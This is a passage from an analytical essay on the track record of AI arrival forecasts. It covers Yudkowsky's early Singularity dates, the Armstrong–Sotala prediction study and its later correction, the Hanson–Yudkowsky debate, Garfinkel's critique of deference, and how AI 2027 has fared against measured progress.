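None of the four supports 2008 as the most likely year, but they don't converge on a better one. Someone who wanted an early date could also always have objected that earlier researchers lacked fast computers or the right theory. The outside view would therefore have been most useful in 2000 for widening the range of forecast dates.

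Looking for the most credible experts would have helped less. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for significant advances in a single summer. It concludes that the proposal's predictions should have seemed the most reliable available at the time, but were wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whose attacks on AI annoyed most of the field, turned out to be far more perceptive.

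### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Researchers at the Singularity Institute later assembled a much larger reference class. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for statements about the future of AI and found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecast gave a range. By that rule, Yudkowsky's "2005 to 2020" becomes 2012.

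Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they examined them. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of AI faces the problem once and may wait decades for the answer. The predictions did vary widely, often by fifty years or more.

They also tested two popular theories about these forecasts. One, a version of Kevin Kelly's Maes-Garreau law, says people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. They rejected it because only 12 (22%) of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death.

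The other theory is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make the work seem important but too late for them to be embarrassed during their careers. The data weakly supported this. Among predictions classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The pattern was similar among 15 predictions that had already failed.

Yudkowsky's forecasts fit this theory only for a while. In 1996 he put the Singularity 29 years ahead, and in March 1999 he put seed AI 21 years ahead, near the middle of the popular range. By January 2001 he expected the Singularity in seven years. That was soon enough for people to check, unlike a forecast that always stays twenty years away.

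The study's best-known conclusion, that experts did no better than non-experts or at least that their predictions were indistinguishable, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on expert authority* rather than on a model or an argument. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI, counted as a non-expert.

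In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction. He explained that there had been a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues appeared before the correction, so it repeats the original conclusion.

Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation. AGI researchers here are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence.

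| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But people trying to build a general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect one within 10 to 25 years, and their answers resembled those of futurists. Working on the problem may make people optimistic, or optimists may choose to work on it. In either case, a reader in 2000 should have expected AI to arrive later than forecast on the Extropians list and SL4, because most of the forecasters there belonged to the two most optimistic groups.

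### The weak inside view

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to forecast on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both wrote. In June, Hanson proposed an outside view of the Singularity. He treated the start of farming and of industry as earlier events of the same kind, because each had sharply raised the rate of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

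The first change made growth almost 280 times as fast, and the second made it 60 times as fast. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Without needing a theory of how AI would work, Hanson thought that such a jump could plausibly come within the next century and that AI was a likely cause.

Yudkowsky replied in November that the outside view suits a student predicting when she will finish her thesis, because her next chapter resembles the last one. An engineer who knows the exact physics of a machine can instead calculate what it will do. He thought the first mind able to redesign itself fit neither case, because no past event was similar enough and nobody knew the mechanism in enough detail to calculate anything. For this he proposed a "weak inside view", which meant picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose, qualitative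 conclusions, and only where the arguments lean heavily to one side. He was willing to say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time would halve.

The new rule excluded the method Yudkowsky had used in 1996, when he halved the doubling time at each step and added up the series. Under it, he could not have named 2008 or 2020. He also described giving up his old Moore's Law extrapolations because the hardware an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence.

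Hanson answered that he and Yudkowsky were both using abstractions, which keep some features of a situation and discard others. He wanted people to check an abstraction on familiar cases before trusting it on a strange one. Economists had tested theories of growth against centuries of data, but Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds had passed no comparable test.

Hanson's comparison has weaknesses too. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A different climate could have delayed farming, and industry might have started earlier among the ancient Greeks or later if Europe had lacked coal. If those dates were partly accidental, three growth rates are weak evidence for predicting a fourth. Choosing the reference class also took much of the judgment that an inside view requires, since Hanson had to decide that farming, industry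 and AI were the same kind of event.

Drawing only qualitative conclusions also protects a forecaster less than it seems to. Yudkowsky gave no year for the small team in a basement that he imagined in the same debate, but later events still counted against his forecast. Leaving out the date avoids errors of timing, but the forecaster can still be wrong about who will build a thing and how.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological comparisons

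In December 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long imaginary dialogue. He argues first with the Moravec of 1988, who expects strong AI around 2010 because supercomputers will then match the brain, and then with a character representing Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a 2020 report on when AI would arrive, which estimated how much computing it would take to train a neural network comparable to a brain and gave a median arrival date of 2050.

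His main argument separates three quantities. H(t) is the computing power available in year t, and K(t) is how much people know about building minds. R(K) is the computing power an AI needs when its builders know that much. AI becomes possible in the first year when:

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec had an excellent graph of H but none of K, and he had no way to find R, because the brain shows only how much computing evolution's design uses. Researchers might need vastly more if they knew very little, or less if they knew enough. Knowing only one of the three quantities, he argued, gives no date.

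Yudkowsky argued against using the brain's computation to predict when AI will arrive by applying the same reasoning to its energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison of computation only because they know less about it. In his view, using several such estimates and a wide range doesn't help if each estimate measures the wrong thing.

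Yudkowsky applied the criticism to "a certain teenaged futurist," quoting his own 1999 estimate that seed AI would arrive in 2020. He wrote that the right answer at the time was "I don't know." He thought people could seldom predict when a new invention would arrive until it was about two years away, and often not even then.

The argument explains his record well. He got H nearly right in 1996. He then moved his date from 2025 to 2008, mainly because he believed he had raised K and lowered R on his own, and he had no test for either belief. But the comparison with the brain gave him the least inaccurate of his dates for the Singularity, which is awkward for his case. He could answer that this was luck. With the inputs people accepted in 1996, the same method gave dates from 2004 to 2034, and a range that wide will often include a year close to the truth.

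He was less cautious about saying which way the 2050 estimate was wrong. He called the method behind it worthless, but also thought 2050 was too late, since people would find cheaper ways to build AI. The character he wrote to represent Open Philanthropy objects that someone who dismisses an estimate as uninformative can't also know which way it is wrong, and he admits "there's some justice to that". On the evidence so far in 2026, he seems to have been right that 2050 was too late. But he gave no year of his own and called naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", so no one can score him against the report he was criticising.

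He also wrote that if developers enlarged the exact GPT design to the size of a brain, its ability would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps around what he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since gone much further with descendants of that design. But they changed the training as well as the size, so he has some grounds to argue that nobody tested the case he described.

### Garfinkel's argument from the track record

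In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity's chance of surviving AI was close to zero. Some readers were frightened mainly because Yudkowsky believed it. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded that June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He took AI risk seriously and recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but argued that people should give Yudkowsky's probability no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

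Two of his main examples were the early forecasts of extinction through nanotechnology by about 2010 and of AI from a small team at around the same time. He thought the nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI. Both times, Yudkowsky held that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone by default, and few experts agreed with him. Yudkowsky had also thought about nanotechnology for years and helped to found an institute partly because of it.

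A critic in the comments objected that Yudkowsky was barely 20 in 1999, and compared the exercise to digging up someone's school essays. The critic, for example, had once believed that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the essay and agreed that it might make the example unfair. But he didn't consider 20 very young, and he saw a difference between an opinion a teenager picks up from other people and an unusual one he develops himself and then builds a career on.

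The critic also argued that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and that a person who visibly learns from a bad forecast deserves more trust than one who blames bad luck. Garfinkel accepted the principle but asked for evidence that it applied to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written at length about failing to see that AI could be dangerous, but Garfinkel could find nothing in which Yudkowsky said he had spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone, had been wrong, and now forecast differently as a result.

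The critic offered the 2021 dialogue, which does admit the 2020 date. In it, Yudkowsky excuses his younger self for giving no probabilities by saying that "almost nobody" did so in 1999. The excuse is weak. Another commenter noted that Hanson had been writing about bets on scientific claims since 1990, and Yudkowsky knew how to state a probability himself, having given a 95% range for nanotechnology in the *Plan* that was badly wrong.

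The third complaint was about how Garfinkel had selected his examples, which he himself had called "cherry-picked". The critic claimed to be able to write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in the movement. Garfinkel replied that he had warned readers repeatedly, and that a biased sample could still show that a record was mixed. He had used old cases because forecasts about new technology take decades to resolve. His reply supports that modest conclusion, but showing that Yudkowsky is *worse* than his peers would require collecting their forecasts in the same way, and many of them never made any.

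Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, built his reply on that last fact. He thought a mixed record was "the price of entry" for people who open up new subjects, and that scoring only those who speak would reward people who say little. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still give his general outlook extra weight. In one example, Ngo was deciding whether to fund work that Yudkowsky thought 90% likely to rest on correct ideas and he himself thought 10% likely. If Yudkowsky's figure is twice what it should be, and his corrected view gets 30% of the weight, the result is:

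0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

That is about double Ngo's own figure, a difference he considered small in such an uncertain field. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought the stakes were far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters to humanity's survival in only one case out of 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the risk is under 50%.

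Garfinkel replied to Ngo that original thinking and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities. The early record supports him. Yudkowsky was discussing self-improving AI two decades before most researchers took it seriously, and nearly every date he gave for it was wrong. However, Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* he would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

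His evidence is also more relevant to some of Yudkowsky's later beliefs than to others. The failed forecasts were about when a technology would arrive, while the later estimate is mostly about what a superhuman AI would do once it existed, which no one has yet been able to check. Overconfidence about timing is some reason to suspect overconfidence about the AI's behavior, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

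### Recent forecasts

If detailed plans always led to dates that were far too early, later detailed forecasts should be far too early as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is as detailed as anything in the *Plan*. It describes AI progress month by month, with AI systems outperforming the best human programmers by March 2027 and runaway self-improvement soon afterwards.

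Early in 2026 the scenario's creators graded its predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, they had expected AI agents to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, and the best result that summer was about 75%.

At 65% of the predicted pace, everything takes about 1.5 times as long as expected, a slightly smaller overrun than on the students' theses. The superhuman programmers would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. Yudkowsky's ten-year plan has already taken more than 2.6 times as long as he allowed. The comparison somewhat favors *AI 2027*, because its first year was the easiest to predict and its most dramatic claims are about later years. Its creators also graded it themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found that Kurzweil's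 predictions did surprisingly well when volunteers marked them, but that he marked his own work very inaccurately.

Kokotajlo's group had two advantages over the Singularity Institute. They could extrapolate from several years of test scores for systems that already worked, so more of their forecast concerned steady, incremental work. They were also predicting what large companies would do and had no product of their own to finish.

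Panels of forecasters have recently made the opposite error. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI's best score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best system reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected a machine to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

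Yudkowsky did slightly better on that question than Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, though neither thought a gold medal by 2025 was likely. In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, while Christiano settled on about 8%.

The panels had training in the outside view and no project to defend. They presumably expected AI to keep improving at about its past pace, but progress was speeding up. Someone who concluded from the Singularity Institute's record that AI forecasts should always be moved later would have made the panels' forecasts even less accurate.

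### What a few linked forecasts can establish

How much the early record proves depends on how many separate failures it contains. Suppose a forecaster is initially equally likely to be sound or overconfident, and that when he is 95% sure of something, he is wrong 5% of the time if he is sound and 40% of the time if he is overconfident. After one failure, the odds that he is overconfident are 8 to 1. Six independent failures would raise them to more than 260,000 to 1, but six restatements of one mistaken belief count as a single failure and leave them at 8 to 1.

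Yudkowsky's dates for AI are mostly restatements. The nanotechnology failure is partly separate, and including it would bring the odds to at most 64 to 1 on these invented numbers. That is still strong evidence that between 1999 and 2002 he was too sure of his dates.

Other people's forecasts add less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because members of the two lists read Vinge and Moravec, argued with one another and worked from similar estimates of the brain. The forecasts also concerned the same event, so one development could make several of them right or wrong together. If researchers had discovered ten years earlier how well large neural networks could learn, AI might have been doing much of its developers' research by 2016, and several forecasts of 2020 would now look shrewd even though the reasoning behind them would have been no better.

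The record also can't show that outsiders would have done better, since few outsiders in 2000 wrote down a date. It gives clearer evidence about Yudkowsky's revision between 1999 and 2001, when he brought his expected date forward by about twelve years, largely because of a design that nobody had programmed. The institute's first milestone, an AI that forms the concept of "three" by itself, could have tested the design, but he changed the date before anyone had tried it.
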